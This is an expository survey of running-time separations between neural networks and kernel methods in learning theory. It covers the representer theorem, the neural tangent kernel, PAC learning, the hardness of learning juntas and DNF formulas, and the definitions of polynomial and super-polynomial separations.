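# Polynomial and super-polynomial running-time separations in learning theory

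## Background: learners, kernels, neural networks and growth rates

Computational learning theory studies how much work an algorithm must do to infer an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. A running-time separation is a proof that one algorithm needs much less time than another on some family of problems. Since about 2019, many of these proofs have compared neural networks with kernel methods, an older and better understood family of algorithms. The questions are whether neural networks can learn in feasible time what kernel methods cannot, and what kind of limitation on kernel methods has been proved.

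Work on the first question is still producing new theorems. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, opens with a version of it and notes that earlier proofs of an advantage for networks each assumed a specific distribution of inputs. The second question is easier to overlook. A suitable kernel method can approximate any continuous function given enough data and time, so "cannot" here almost always means that the resources it needs grow too fast as the problems get larger. For instance, Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, counts the fixed functions that a kernel method would have to combine, and proves that for one family of problems this count outgrows every fixed power of the input size.

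### Examples, targets and errors

In supervised learning, an algorithm (the learner) receives n training examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is the answer the learner should reproduce. We call d the input dimension. For example, a 28 × 28 pixel grey-scale picture has d = 784.

The labels come from an unknown function f*, called the target. The theorist assumes that f* belongs to a known set of functions, called the hypothesis class. For example, the class might contain every product of two coordinates, such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. The problem is trivial if the class contains only one function, because a learner built for that function could output it and ignore the data. There is usually one class for every d, so a theorem about "a class" is about a sequence of problems that grow with d.

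The inputs are independent draws from a probability distribution, called the input distribution. After training, the learner outputs a predictor f̂, and the test error measures how well f̂ does on fresh inputs from the same distribution. This error is usually the probability that f̂(x) differs from f*(x) for ±1 labels, and the average of (f̂(x) − f*(x))² for real-valued labels. The letter ε denotes the allowed error. Two trivial baselines are a coin flip, which errs half the time on ±1 labels, and the best constant predictor, whose squared error equals the variance of the target. Some of the strongest negative results show that a learner barely improves on such a baseline.

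Running time is the number of elementary operations (additions, multiplications, comparisons) that the learner performs before it outputs f̂. It is at least n, because reading an example takes at least one operation, and reading all d of its coordinates takes d. So a proof that a learner needs d⁵ examples also proves that it needs at least d⁵ steps.

A modest number of examples may contain enough information to identify the target even when extracting that information takes an enormous amount of time. Barzilai notes that finding the network that best fits the data can require few examples and still be computationally hard. Training a network with P adjustable numbers takes on the order of P × n operations if it processes each of n examples once.

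### Kernel methods

The simplest learner fits a weighted sum of the coordinates, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. No such sum equals x₁x₂. A kernel method also fits a linear function, but first replaces x with a longer list of numbers φ(x), called its features. If the list includes all products of two coordinates, x₁x₂ becomes a linear function of φ(x) with a single nonzero weight. The predictor is f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. The feature map φ is fixed before any labels are available, so only the weights w depend on the labels.

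The list φ(x) can be too long to write down, or infinite. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain how these methods get around that. The algorithms need only the kernel K(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩, a single number that measures how similar two inputs are, and there is often a shortcut for computing it. Take K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩² with two coordinates:

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

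The right-hand side is the dot product of the lists (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²) and (z₁², z₁z₂, z₂z₁, z₂²). In general, ⟨x, z⟩ᵖ is the dot product of two such lists, each containing all dᵖ ordered products of p coordinates. With d = 1,000 and p = 3, each list has a billion features, but evaluating K takes about two thousand operations.

To choose the weights, kernel ridge regression (a standard example) minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training examples plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the length of w. The resulting predictor always has the form

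f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

where x₁, …, xₙ are now the n training inputs. This is the representer theorem. As Hofmann and colleagues state it, the theorem covers any loss that depends only on the predictions at the training inputs, with any penalty that strictly increases with the length of w.

The reason is geometric. Split w into a part that is a combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part contributes zero to every training prediction, so it cannot reduce the loss, but it makes w longer and so raises the penalty. The minimizer has no such part. (If the penalty is not strictly increasing, other minimizers may exist, but there is always an equally good one of this form.)

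A kernel method therefore has exactly n numbers to choose, α₁ to αₙ. For ridge regression, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives the closed formula α = (H + λI)⁻¹y, where H is the n × n matrix of the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Gaussian elimination solves this in roughly n³ operations. So if K is quick to evaluate, a kernel method that needs few examples also needs little time, which is not true of learners in general.

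The predictor lies in the span of K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·), a space of dimension at most n that depends on the training inputs but not on the labels. This is a weakness of the method, because if a hypothesis class contains many very different functions, there may be no low-dimensional space that approximates all of them well. The lower bounds for kernel methods use this fact.

### Two-layer networks and gradient descent

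The simplest neural network in this literature has two layers:

f(x) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩)

Each of the N terms is a neuron, and N is the width of the network. A neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation, to a weighted sum of the coordinates. The activation is often the ReLU function max(t, 0). Each wᵢ is a list of d weights and each aᵢ is a single weight, so the network has N(d + 1) parameters, written together as θ.

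We can read this formula as a linear fit with the N features σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). If training changes only the aᵢ and leaves the wᵢ at their random initial values, the network is a fixed-feature learner, known as the random features model. Ordinary neural network training also adjusts the wᵢ.

It does so by gradient descent. Let L(θ) be the average error on the training examples. Starting from random parameters, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the error rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

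θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The step size η is called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step.

With frozen features and squared error, L is convex, and gradient descent with a small enough step reaches a minimum. Once the wᵢ are also trained, L is generally not convex and this guarantee no longer holds. Many parameter settings may fit the training data about equally well but give very different predictions on new inputs. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, argue that one therefore cannot separate the statistics of networks from the optimization algorithm, which determines the near-minimizer reached. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, specify a deep learning system by its architecture, dataset, objective,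 and learning rule, including the starting point. A claim that "neural networks learn this class" is incomplete unless it specifies all of these. Showing that a small network computes the target is not enough, because gradient descent might never find that network.

### The neural tangent kernel and feature learning

A very wide network can turn into a kernel method even when all of its weights are free to move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) discovered this in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and a rough count shows why it happens. Suppose the output of the two-layer network carries a factor 1/√N to keep its size moderate as N grows. Changing one neuron's weights then moves the output by about 1/√N times the size of the change. If every neuron shifts by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, the total effect is N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The curvature terms, which involve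 the square of each shift, add up to only N × 1/√N × 1/N = 1/√N, which vanishes as the width grows.

What remains is the straight-line approximation around the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f₀(x)⟩

Here f₀ is the network before training, and ∇f₀(x) lists the derivatives of its output with respect to each parameter. This is a linear fit with feature map φ(x) = ∇f₀(x), which the random initialization fixes. The dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, this kernel approaches a non-random limit and stays constant during training. They also showed that the limit depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. In that limit, training the network by gradient descent is the same as training a kernel method by gradient descent. Theorists call this the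 lazy or kernel regime.

The result gave theorists a case in which they could prove that training succeeds, because the problem becomes convex again. But a network in the lazy regime can do nothing that its own tangent kernel cannot, so a proof that networks beat all kernel methods has to use networks outside that regime.

A wide network can train outside the lazy regime. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, gives an informal derivation showing that requiring a wide network to train properly leaves one degree of freedom in the choice of learning rate and initial weight size. The network is lazy at one end of this range and learns features at the other, meaning that the weights wᵢ move enough for the labels to change the functions σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

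In a simulation from the 2020 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues showed how much the error can depend on the features. The target was a sum of cubic terms, xⱼ³ − 3xⱼ, one for each coordinate, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in 30 or 50 dimensions. A fit with the tangent features of randomly initialized neurons did no better than a constant. The researchers then pointed each neuron's weights along one of the coordinate axes and fitted only the outer weights aᵢ by ordinary least squares, which brought the error well below that of the constant. They used their knowledge of the target to choose the axes. A network that learns features has to find such directions from the labels, and the theorems try to establish how long gradient descent takes to do that.

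However, kernel methods sometimes match neural networks. In their 2021 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a two-layer network and several fixed-feature methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, and got comparable accuracy from all of them except a plain linear fit. The network was clearly more accurate only after they added high-frequency noise to the pictures. Which method performs better depends on the target and the inputs, so every separation theorem has to specify the target class and input distributions it covers.

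### Growth rates

A separation compares how two running times grow with the input dimension d. The table gives five growth rates at four values of d, rounded to two significant figures where not exact.

| d | d² | d³ | d¹⁰ | d^(log₂ d) | 2ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 2,100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
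| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10³⁰¹⁰²⁹ |

The rates d², d³ and d¹⁰ are polynomial because their exponents stay fixed as d grows. In d^(log₂ d), the exponent grows with d, from 3.3 at d = 10 to about 20 at d = 1,000,000. This rate is quasi-polynomial, and 2ᵈ is exponential. Both are super-polynomial, meaning that they eventually exceed dᶜ for every constant c. The usual shorthand for a super-polynomial rate is d^ω(1), where ω(1) stands for any exponent that grows without limit. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses this notation to state its lower bound for kernel methods.

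Doubling d multiplies the polynomials d², d³ and d¹⁰ by 4, 8 and 1,024 respectively, whatever the value of d. For super-polynomial functions, the factor grows with d. Doubling d multiplies d^(log₂ d) by 2d², which is 200 at d = 10 and two million at d = 1,000, and it squares 2ᵈ.

A super-polynomial rate can stay below a polynomial one until d is large, however. The quasi-polynomial rate d^(log₂ d) stays below d¹⁰ until d reaches 1,024. At d = 100, on a machine that performs a billion operations a second, a learner that takes d^(log₂ d) steps finishes in under six hours, while one that takes d¹⁰ steps needs about 3,200 years. The polynomial learner is faster only once d exceeds 1,024, and by then both need around 10³⁰ operations, which would take the same machine more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

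## When a learner counts as efficient

Theorists call a learner efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The convention comes from the theory of algorithms, where it dates from the mid-1960s. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made it part of a definition of learning in 1984.

### Polynomial time as the standard

*Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (Edmonds, 1965) describes an algorithm that finds the largest set of edges in a graph such that no two share an endpoint. Trying every set of edges also solves the problem, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Edmonds's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows at most as about the fourth power of the number of vertices. Edmonds called an algorithm "good" if its running time grows only "algebraically", like a fixed power of the problem size, and argued that whether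 a good algorithm exists is a proper mathematical question.

Alan Cobham arrived at the same boundary in a 1964 lecture, published the next year, about functions that a machine can compute in time polynomial in the length of the input. He gave two reasons for singling out these functions. First, the set of such functions does not depend on the machine. Moving a program from one ordinary computer to another may turn d² steps into d³ or d⁴, but the running time stays polynomial. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can factor whole numbers in polynomial time and nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that does. Second, combining polynomial-time procedures produces another polynomial-time procedure. For example, kernel ridge regression takes roughly n³ operations, which becomes roughly d⁶ when n = d².

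The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the claim that the feasible problems are the ones solvable in polynomial time. It is a convention, not a theorem, and Edmonds conceded that it is rough in practice because the problems people try to solve have bounded size.

### Valiant's definition

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which classes of functions a machine can learn in a "reasonable (polynomial) number of steps". He answered with a model now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. He also considered examples with missing coordinates and learners that can ask questions. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) describes the version that became standard, in which the learner sees only complete random examples.

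Let the inputs be lists of d bits and the labels 0 or 1. Let H₁, H₂, H₃, … be a sequence of hypothesis classes, where H_d contains functions of d bits. An algorithm A learns this sequence efficiently if there is a polynomial p such that the following holds for every d, every target f* in H_d, every input distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1:

- Given ε, δ and independent examples (x, f*(x)) with x drawn from D, the algorithm stops within p(d, 1/ε, 1/δ, size(f*)) steps.
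- With probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a predictor f̂ whose error under D is at most ε.

The quantifiers for the algorithm A and the polynomial p come first, so the same A and p have to work for everything quantified after them.

"Every distribution" means that A must work without knowledge of D, even if an adversary chooses D. The test uses the same D as the training, so inputs that D rarely produces hardly affect the error. The allowance ε is needed because no learner can find out about inputs that never appear in its sample. The allowance δ covers unlucky samples, since all n examples could be the same input. Making δ small takes little extra time or data, because the learner can run about log(1/δ) times on new data and keep the predictor that does best on a further sample.

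The last parameter, size(f*), gives the learner more time when the target is more complicated. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, measure the size of a Boolean formula by the smallest number of symbols needed to write it. Without this allowance, a learner that outputs formulas could fail just because the target takes too long to write down.

Efficiency also requires that f̂ be quick to evaluate. Otherwise A could output its training data with an instruction to search H_d for a function that fits, postponing all the work until someone asked for a prediction.

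Conjunctions are the simplest class that meets the definition. A literal is a bit or its negation, and a conjunction is an AND of literals, such as x₁ AND (NOT x₄). The learner starts with the AND of all 2d literals. For each example with label 1, it removes every literal that is false on that example. It never removes a literal that belongs to the target, so the remaining conjunction agrees with all the training examples.

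To see how many examples this takes, consider a predictor with error above ε. It agrees with n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the learner chooses among M possible predictors, the chance that any bad one survives is at most M·e^(−εn). This is no more than δ once

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)).

A conjunction can include each of the d bits as is, negate it, or leave it out, so there are M = 3ᵈ conjunctions and ln M is about 1.1d. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 110,000 examples are enough, and checking 2,000 literals against each example takes about 220 million operations.

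### Why the class has to grow with d

Suppose that the class contained only functions of 784 bits. There are 2^(2^784) such functions. Trying them all would take an enormous number of steps, but for given ε and δ that number would be a constant, and a constant is a polynomial. Every class with a fixed d would therefore count as efficiently learnable, and the definition would not distinguish between them. It can distinguish between classes only when a single polynomial must bound the running time for infinitely many values of d, which is why Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, defines a hypothesis class as a sequence with one entry per dimension.

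This means that a single real problem is neither polynomial nor super-polynomial. Suppose that a label depends on 10 unknown bits out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 bits to choose from. That problem belongs to several sequences:

| Number k of relevant bits | Value at d = 1,000 | Growth in the number of sets to try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for every d | 10 | polynomial, about d¹⁰ |
| log₂ d, rounded | 10 | quasi-polynomial |
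| d/100 | 10 | exponential, about 2^(0.08d) |

Nothing about the problem at d = 1,000 favours one row over another. The theorist picks the row by deciding how k should grow.

### Choices inside the definition

Whether a learner counts as efficient can depend on whether its running time may grow with the target's size. With k = d/100, the number of sets of k bits is exponential in d. But a table that lists the label for every setting of the k bits has 2ᵏ entries, and the number of sets is only about the eighth power of 2ᵏ. If size(f*) means the length of this table, trying every set takes time polynomial in d and size(f*).

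Valiant's definition also requires the running time to be polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. A learner that takes d^(1/ε) steps fails this requirement. Its running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but it needs d¹⁰ steps for 10% error and d¹⁰⁰ for 1%.

Another choice is what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a member of the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. Pitt and Valiant proved early results on the hardness of proper learning, and Servedio sketches the argument for three-term DNF formulas, which are ORs of three conjunctions (terms). The argument starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

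In a graph with d vertices, each vertex i gives a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere. Each edge gives a negative example with 0s at its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere. If the graph has a three-colouring, each colour gets a term, which is the AND of the bits of all vertices that do not have that colour. Each vertex's example satisfies the term for its colour, because that term omits the vertex's bit. An edge's example satisfies no term, because its endpoints differ in colour and so every term contains at least one of the two zero bits. Conversely, if three terms fit all the examples, giving each vertex the colour of a term that its example satisfies produces a valid colouring. Two neighbours cannot share a term, because that term could contain neither neighbour's bit, plain or negated, and would wrongly accept the example for the edge between them.

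A proper learner run on the uniform distribution over these examples, with ε smaller than one over their number, has to fit every example. It would therefore solve the colouring problem in randomized polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

An improper learner, whose output need not be a three-term DNF, avoids the obstacle. Multiplying out a three-term DNF gives an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of three literals, one from each term. With d input bits, there are at most (2d)³ such clauses. The learner treats each clause as a new input bit and runs the striking-out algorithm for conjunctions. It runs in polynomial time and predicts just as well.

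Neural networks and kernel methods are improper learners because they output a network or a weighted sum of kernel values, regardless of the target's form. Results about proper learning therefore do not apply to comparisons between the two.

Fixing the input distribution can also change whether a class can be learned in polynomial time. One example is the class of DNF formulas in which each variable appears at most once. Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant showed in 1987 that an algorithm can learn this class in polynomial time when the inputs are uniform, meaning that every string of d bits is equally likely. They also showed that if the class can be learned in polynomial time under every distribution, then so can all DNFs of polynomial size. Servedio notes that learning all of those DNFs seems hard.

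### Weak learning and boosting

A weak learner only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. Its error may be as high as 1/2 − γ, where the advantage γ is at least one over a polynomial in d. For distribution-free learning, Robert Schapire found a way in 1990 to convert any efficient weak learner into an efficient accurate one, so no class in this setting is easy to learn weakly but hard to learn accurately.

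The conversion is known as boosting. It runs the weak learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that the last predictor got wrong. The final predictor is a weighted vote of the predictors from all rounds. In AdaBoost, a later version by Yoav Freund and Schapire, the vote misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples after T rounds with advantage γ. With γ = 0.1, about 230 rounds bring this below 1%.

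Patel uses boosting to learn a family of DNFs with m terms, one for each block of the input. If the labels are unbalanced, a constant predictor already has an advantage. Otherwise, nearly half of the inputs have label 1, and each of these makes at least one of the m terms true, so some term is true with probability at least 1/(3m). No term is true on an input with label 0, so predicting with that term alone is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m) under any distribution. This argument works for any m-term DNF. The slow step is finding a conjunction that predicts nearly as well as the good term.

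Boosting needs a weak learner that works on every distribution, because reweighting the examples produces a new distribution in each round. A weak learner that only works on uniform inputs has no guarantee after the first round. This matters for monotone functions, where switching a bit from 0 to 1 never switches the label from 1 to 0. Under uniform inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm by Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer learns any monotone function with an advantage of order (log d)/√d. Servedio reports that this matches a proven limit for polynomial-time learners, so in this setting they can learn monotone functions weakly but not accurately.

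Boosting also strengthens negative results. If no efficient learner can reach 10% error under every distribution, then none can achieve even a 1/poly(d) advantage over a coin flip under every distribution. Vardi uses this to extend his hardness theorems.

### Functions of k unknown bits

A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its d input bits. There are at most C(d, k)·2^(2ᵏ) k-juntas, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of d, so the bound on n above gives the number of examples. The learner can try every set of k bits until it finds one where all training examples that agree on those bits have the same label.

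For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, this takes about 270 examples when k = 3 and about 7,700 when k = 10. If checking one set against one example takes one operation, then at a billion operations a second the search takes up to 45 seconds for k = 3 and up to 64 billion years for k = 10. Both running times are polynomial in d if k stays fixed, since the number of sets grows like dᵏ.

For arbitrary distributions, no known algorithm has an exponent substantially better than k. For uniform inputs, *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) records improvements to roughly d^(0.7k) and then d^(0.6k), and the survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) still gives d^(0.6k) as the best. At d = 1,000 and k = 10, going from dᵏ to d^(0.6k) cuts 10³⁰ to 10¹⁸, but the exponent still grows with k. The hard part is finding the relevant bits. If the target is a parity of k bits and the inputs are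 uniform, any set of fewer than k bits gives no information about the label. A learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels can find the relevant bits by binary search, and needs only time polynomial in d and 2ᵏ.

When k grows with d, all of these random-example algorithms become super-polynomial, and recent work suggests this is unavoidable for distribution-free learning. In 2010, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson derived hardness for k of order log d from two assumptions they introduced. Vardi, with AI assistance, mainly from GPT-6 Astra, derives a stronger result from learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. The task in LWE is to distinguish linear equations in m unknowns, each with a small random error, from equations with random right-hand sides, where all arithmetic is modulo a whole number q.

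The proof uses an encryption scheme by Oded Regev, in which the public key is a list of such noisy equations and the secret key is their solution. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt random bits, producing unlimited labelled examples whose inputs are the encrypted messages and whose labels are the bits inside them. The target is the decryption function, so a learner that predicts the labels of new messages has broken the scheme.

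Decryption normally depends on the whole message, so Vardi expands the input by cutting the message into blocks and replacing each block with a table of its dot products with every possible piece of the secret key. Decryption then needs only one entry per table. Longer blocks mean fewer entries to read but much larger tables, so k goes down as d goes up.

Suppose no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(o(m)), where o(m) is any exponent growing more slowly than m. Then no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, exists for k-juntas once k grows faster than log log d × log log log d. For k = log d, the same assumption rules out running times of the form d^(o(log d/(log log d)²)), so brute force, at d^(O(log d)), is close to the best possible. A weaker assumption, which excludes only algorithms with running time 2^(O(m^(2/3))), still gives hardness for k of order √(log d) × (log log d)², which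 is below log d.

Vardi leaves open the cases where k grows even more slowly and where the inputs are uniform. The proof does not cover uniform inputs because encrypted messages, once expanded into tables, are far from uniform bit strings.

### DNF formulas

In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), Valiant studied DNFs partly because people seem to like expressing knowledge in that form. The long-standing goal has been to learn DNFs with polynomially many terms in polynomial time.

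For arbitrary distributions, the best known running time for these DNFs is 2^(Õ(d^(1/3))), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. It comes from a 2004 theorem by Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, which shows that for every DNF with s terms, there is a polynomial of degree about d^(1/3) log s whose sign gives the correct label on every input. The learner fits a linear function of all products of up to that many bits, and these features are fixed in advance, as in a kernel method. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had already proved in the 1960s that one particular DNF needs degree of order d^(1/3), so low-degree products alone cannot do much better.

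Uniform inputs make the problem much easier. A term with t literals is true on a uniform input with probability 2^(−t). In a DNF with 1,000 terms, deleting every term with more than 20 literals changes the label on fewer than 0.05% of inputs. The learner therefore only has to consider short terms, which are few enough that Karsten Verbeurgt obtained a running time of d^(O(log(d/ε))) in 1990. Under an arbitrary distribution, long terms may be true too often to ignore.

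As of late 2026, the evidence against a polynomial-time, distribution-free learner is strong. Any k-junta is a DNF with at most 2ᵏ terms, one for each setting of the k bits that gives label 1, so Vardi's theorem also applies to DNFs of polynomial size. Earlier, in 2021, Amit Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for DNFs with any growing number of terms, under a different cryptographic assumption. But Vardi's theorem only excludes running times up to slightly below d^(log d), while the best known algorithm takes far longer, 2^(Õ(d^(1/3))).

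For uniform inputs, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that learns DNFs from random examples or proved that none exists. Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026), in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, still cite quasi-polynomial upper bounds. They prove, partly with computer-checked arguments, that a learner that sees only approximate averages over the data needs super-polynomial resources even for DNFs without negations. They point out that this does not rule out a polynomial-time learner that uses individual examples. Such a learner for all polynomial-size DNFs would also have to learn (log d)-juntas under uniform inputs, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. If the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels, an algorithm Jeffrey Jackson published in 1997 learns DNFs under the uniform distribution in polynomial time.

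### Few examples, too much time

This difficulty comes from the computation needed to find a predictor that fits the examples, not from a shortage of data. There are at most 3^(ds) DNFs with s terms, so about 1.1ds/ε examples are enough under any distribution. With d = s = 1,000 and 10% error, that is about 11 million examples.

The gap is widest for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit with polynomially many gates has a description of polynomial length, so polynomially many examples are enough to identify it to within any given error. But such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most of cryptography relies). No polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. An efficient learner could, because it would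 predict new values of the pseudorandom function, and no algorithm can predict those of a random one. Under this assumption, then, no efficient learner can learn all circuits of polynomial size, even if the inputs are uniform and it can request labels for inputs it chooses. Small neural networks can simulate these circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient learner can learn every function they compute.

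Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the data whenever one exists, and by the bound on n, that algorithm would be an efficient learner for every class of polynomial-size circuits. A proof that no efficient algorithm of any kind learns such a class would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still open. Lower bounds for restricted families of learners, such as those that fit a linear function of fixed features, need no such assumption.

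## Two kinds of separation between learners

In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li compare their main theorem with one they published the year before about three-layer networks. Both theorems show networks outperforming kernel methods. They call the older result "poly vs. bigger poly" and the new one a "poly vs. super-poly" separation in running time, which they say traditional theoretical computer science would call "efficient vs non-efficient".

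The reason, given in a footnote, is that the targets in the older paper had as many hidden neurons as outputs. With one output there is one hidden neuron, and the theorem gives no gap. With any constant number of outputs, the gap is between d and d^O(1), where the exponent O(1) does not grow with d. So whether a separation is called polynomial or super-polynomial depends on which quantities stay fixed as d grows, and a definition has to specify them.

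### Definitions

Fix an error ε and a sequence of hypothesis classes H₁, H₂, …, each with its own input distribution. Let T_A(d) be the time that learner A needs to reach error ε with probability at least 0.9 on the hardest target in H_d. Let F be the family of competing learners, such as all kernel methods.

- **Polynomial separation.** There are constants a < b such that, for all large d, T_A(d) ≤ dᵃ and every learner B in F has T_B(d) ≥ dᵇ. Some learner in F still runs in polynomial time.
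- **Super-polynomial separation.** There is a constant a such that T_A(d) ≤ dᵃ for all large d. For every constant c there is a d₀ such that T_B(d) > dᶜ for every B in F and every d ≥ d₀.

A super-polynomial separation requires a single sequence of classes on which a network runs in polynomial time and the running time of kernel methods grows faster than dᶜ for every c. Suppose instead that each c has its own sequence of classes, on which a network takes d² steps and kernel methods need dᶜ. Each of these sequences gives only a polynomial separation, even though c can be arbitrarily large.

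"Super-polynomial" is also slightly stronger than "not polynomial". *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) defines a function r as super-polynomial if p(d)/r(d) goes to zero for every polynomial p. A learner that takes 2ᵈ steps when d is even and d² when d is odd is not efficient, but its running time is not super-polynomial under this definition.

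A theorem of either kind consists of a sequence of classes, an upper bound for one learner, and a lower bound for the other. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2022) gives an example. The target is the indicator of a ball, which equals 1 when the input's length is at most some radius between 1 and 2, and equals 0 otherwise. The inputs come from a heavy-tailed distribution that is the same in every direction. For the upper bound, gradient descent trains a network that applies one extra nonlinear function to its output, and reaches any squared error ε in time polynomial in the input dimension d and 1/ε. For the lower bound, any algorithm that outputs an ordinary two-layer network has squared error at least c/d⁴, for a constant c, unless it runs for time exponential in d. This is because a smaller error would require exponentially many neurons, and writing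 them down takes exponential time.

But c/d⁴ is a very small error. At d = 100 it is c divided by a hundred million, so this theorem leaves open whether a two-layer network can quickly learn the ball to within 1%. Safran and Lee also prove that the ordinary network gets stuck at a constant error, but this second theorem uses different input distributions and only covers training by a standard form of gradient descent.

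The error level differs considerably between papers. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) surveys earlier separations, most of which show that kernels do worse than gradient descent without showing that kernels do badly. Its own theorems bound how much a kernel method can improve on the trivial predictor.

### Letting the exponent grow

A polynomial separation often has an adjustable parameter. Suppose for every k there is a class on which kernel methods need dᵏ steps and a network needs C(k)·d³, where C(k) does not depend on d. For any fixed k above 3, this is a polynomial separation.

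Letting k depend on d gives a new sequence. Kernel methods need d^(k(d)) steps, which is super-polynomial if k(d) grows without limit. The network takes at most d⁴ steps as long as C(k(d)) ≤ d, so the size of C determines how fast k can grow. The table uses the largest k allowed at d = 1,000,000.

| C(k) | Growth of k with d | k at d = 10⁶ | Network steps | Kernel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ᵏ | log₂ d | 19 | 5.2 × 10²³ | 10¹¹⁴ |
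| kᵏ | of order log d / log log d | 7 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 10⁴² |
| 2^(2ᵏ) | log₂ log₂ d | 4 | 6.6 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |

All three rows are super-polynomial separations, but in the last one the kernel method takes only about 15 times as long as the network at a million dimensions. The value of k can grow even more slowly. If C(k) is a tower of k twos (2, 4, 16, 65,536, …), k stays at 4 until d reaches 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

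However fast C grows, some k(d) grows slowly enough to keep C(k(d)) below d. Rapidly growing constants therefore weaken the separation without eliminating it. But they prevent k from growing faster. For example, if C(k) = 2^(2ᵏ) and k = log₂ d, the network itself takes 2ᵈ·d³ steps.

The argument fails if the network's exponent also grows with k. Safran and Lee describe a 2020 result by Chen and colleagues in which one training method learns degree-p polynomials with width d^(p/2), while training in the tangent-kernel regime needs width dᵖ. If p grows with d, both widths become super-polynomial, so neither method is efficient.

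*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves a theorem of the more useful kind. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on the input only through r hidden directions, all of which must show up in the target's average curvature. Tangent-kernel methods need about dᵖ examples to learn polynomials of degree p, while a two-layer network needs about d²r + d·rᵖ to learn this target. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 10, the kernel methods need 10³⁰ examples and the network needs about 3 million.

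The power of d on the network's side is at most 2 for every p, but the bounds may not support letting p grow, because Damian and colleagues treat p as a constant and may therefore omit factors that depend on it. The network's error bound also contains an explicit factor of κ^(2p), where κ is large if some hidden direction shows up only faintly in the average curvature. With κ = 2 and p = 10, this factor multiplies the d·rᵖ term by about a million.

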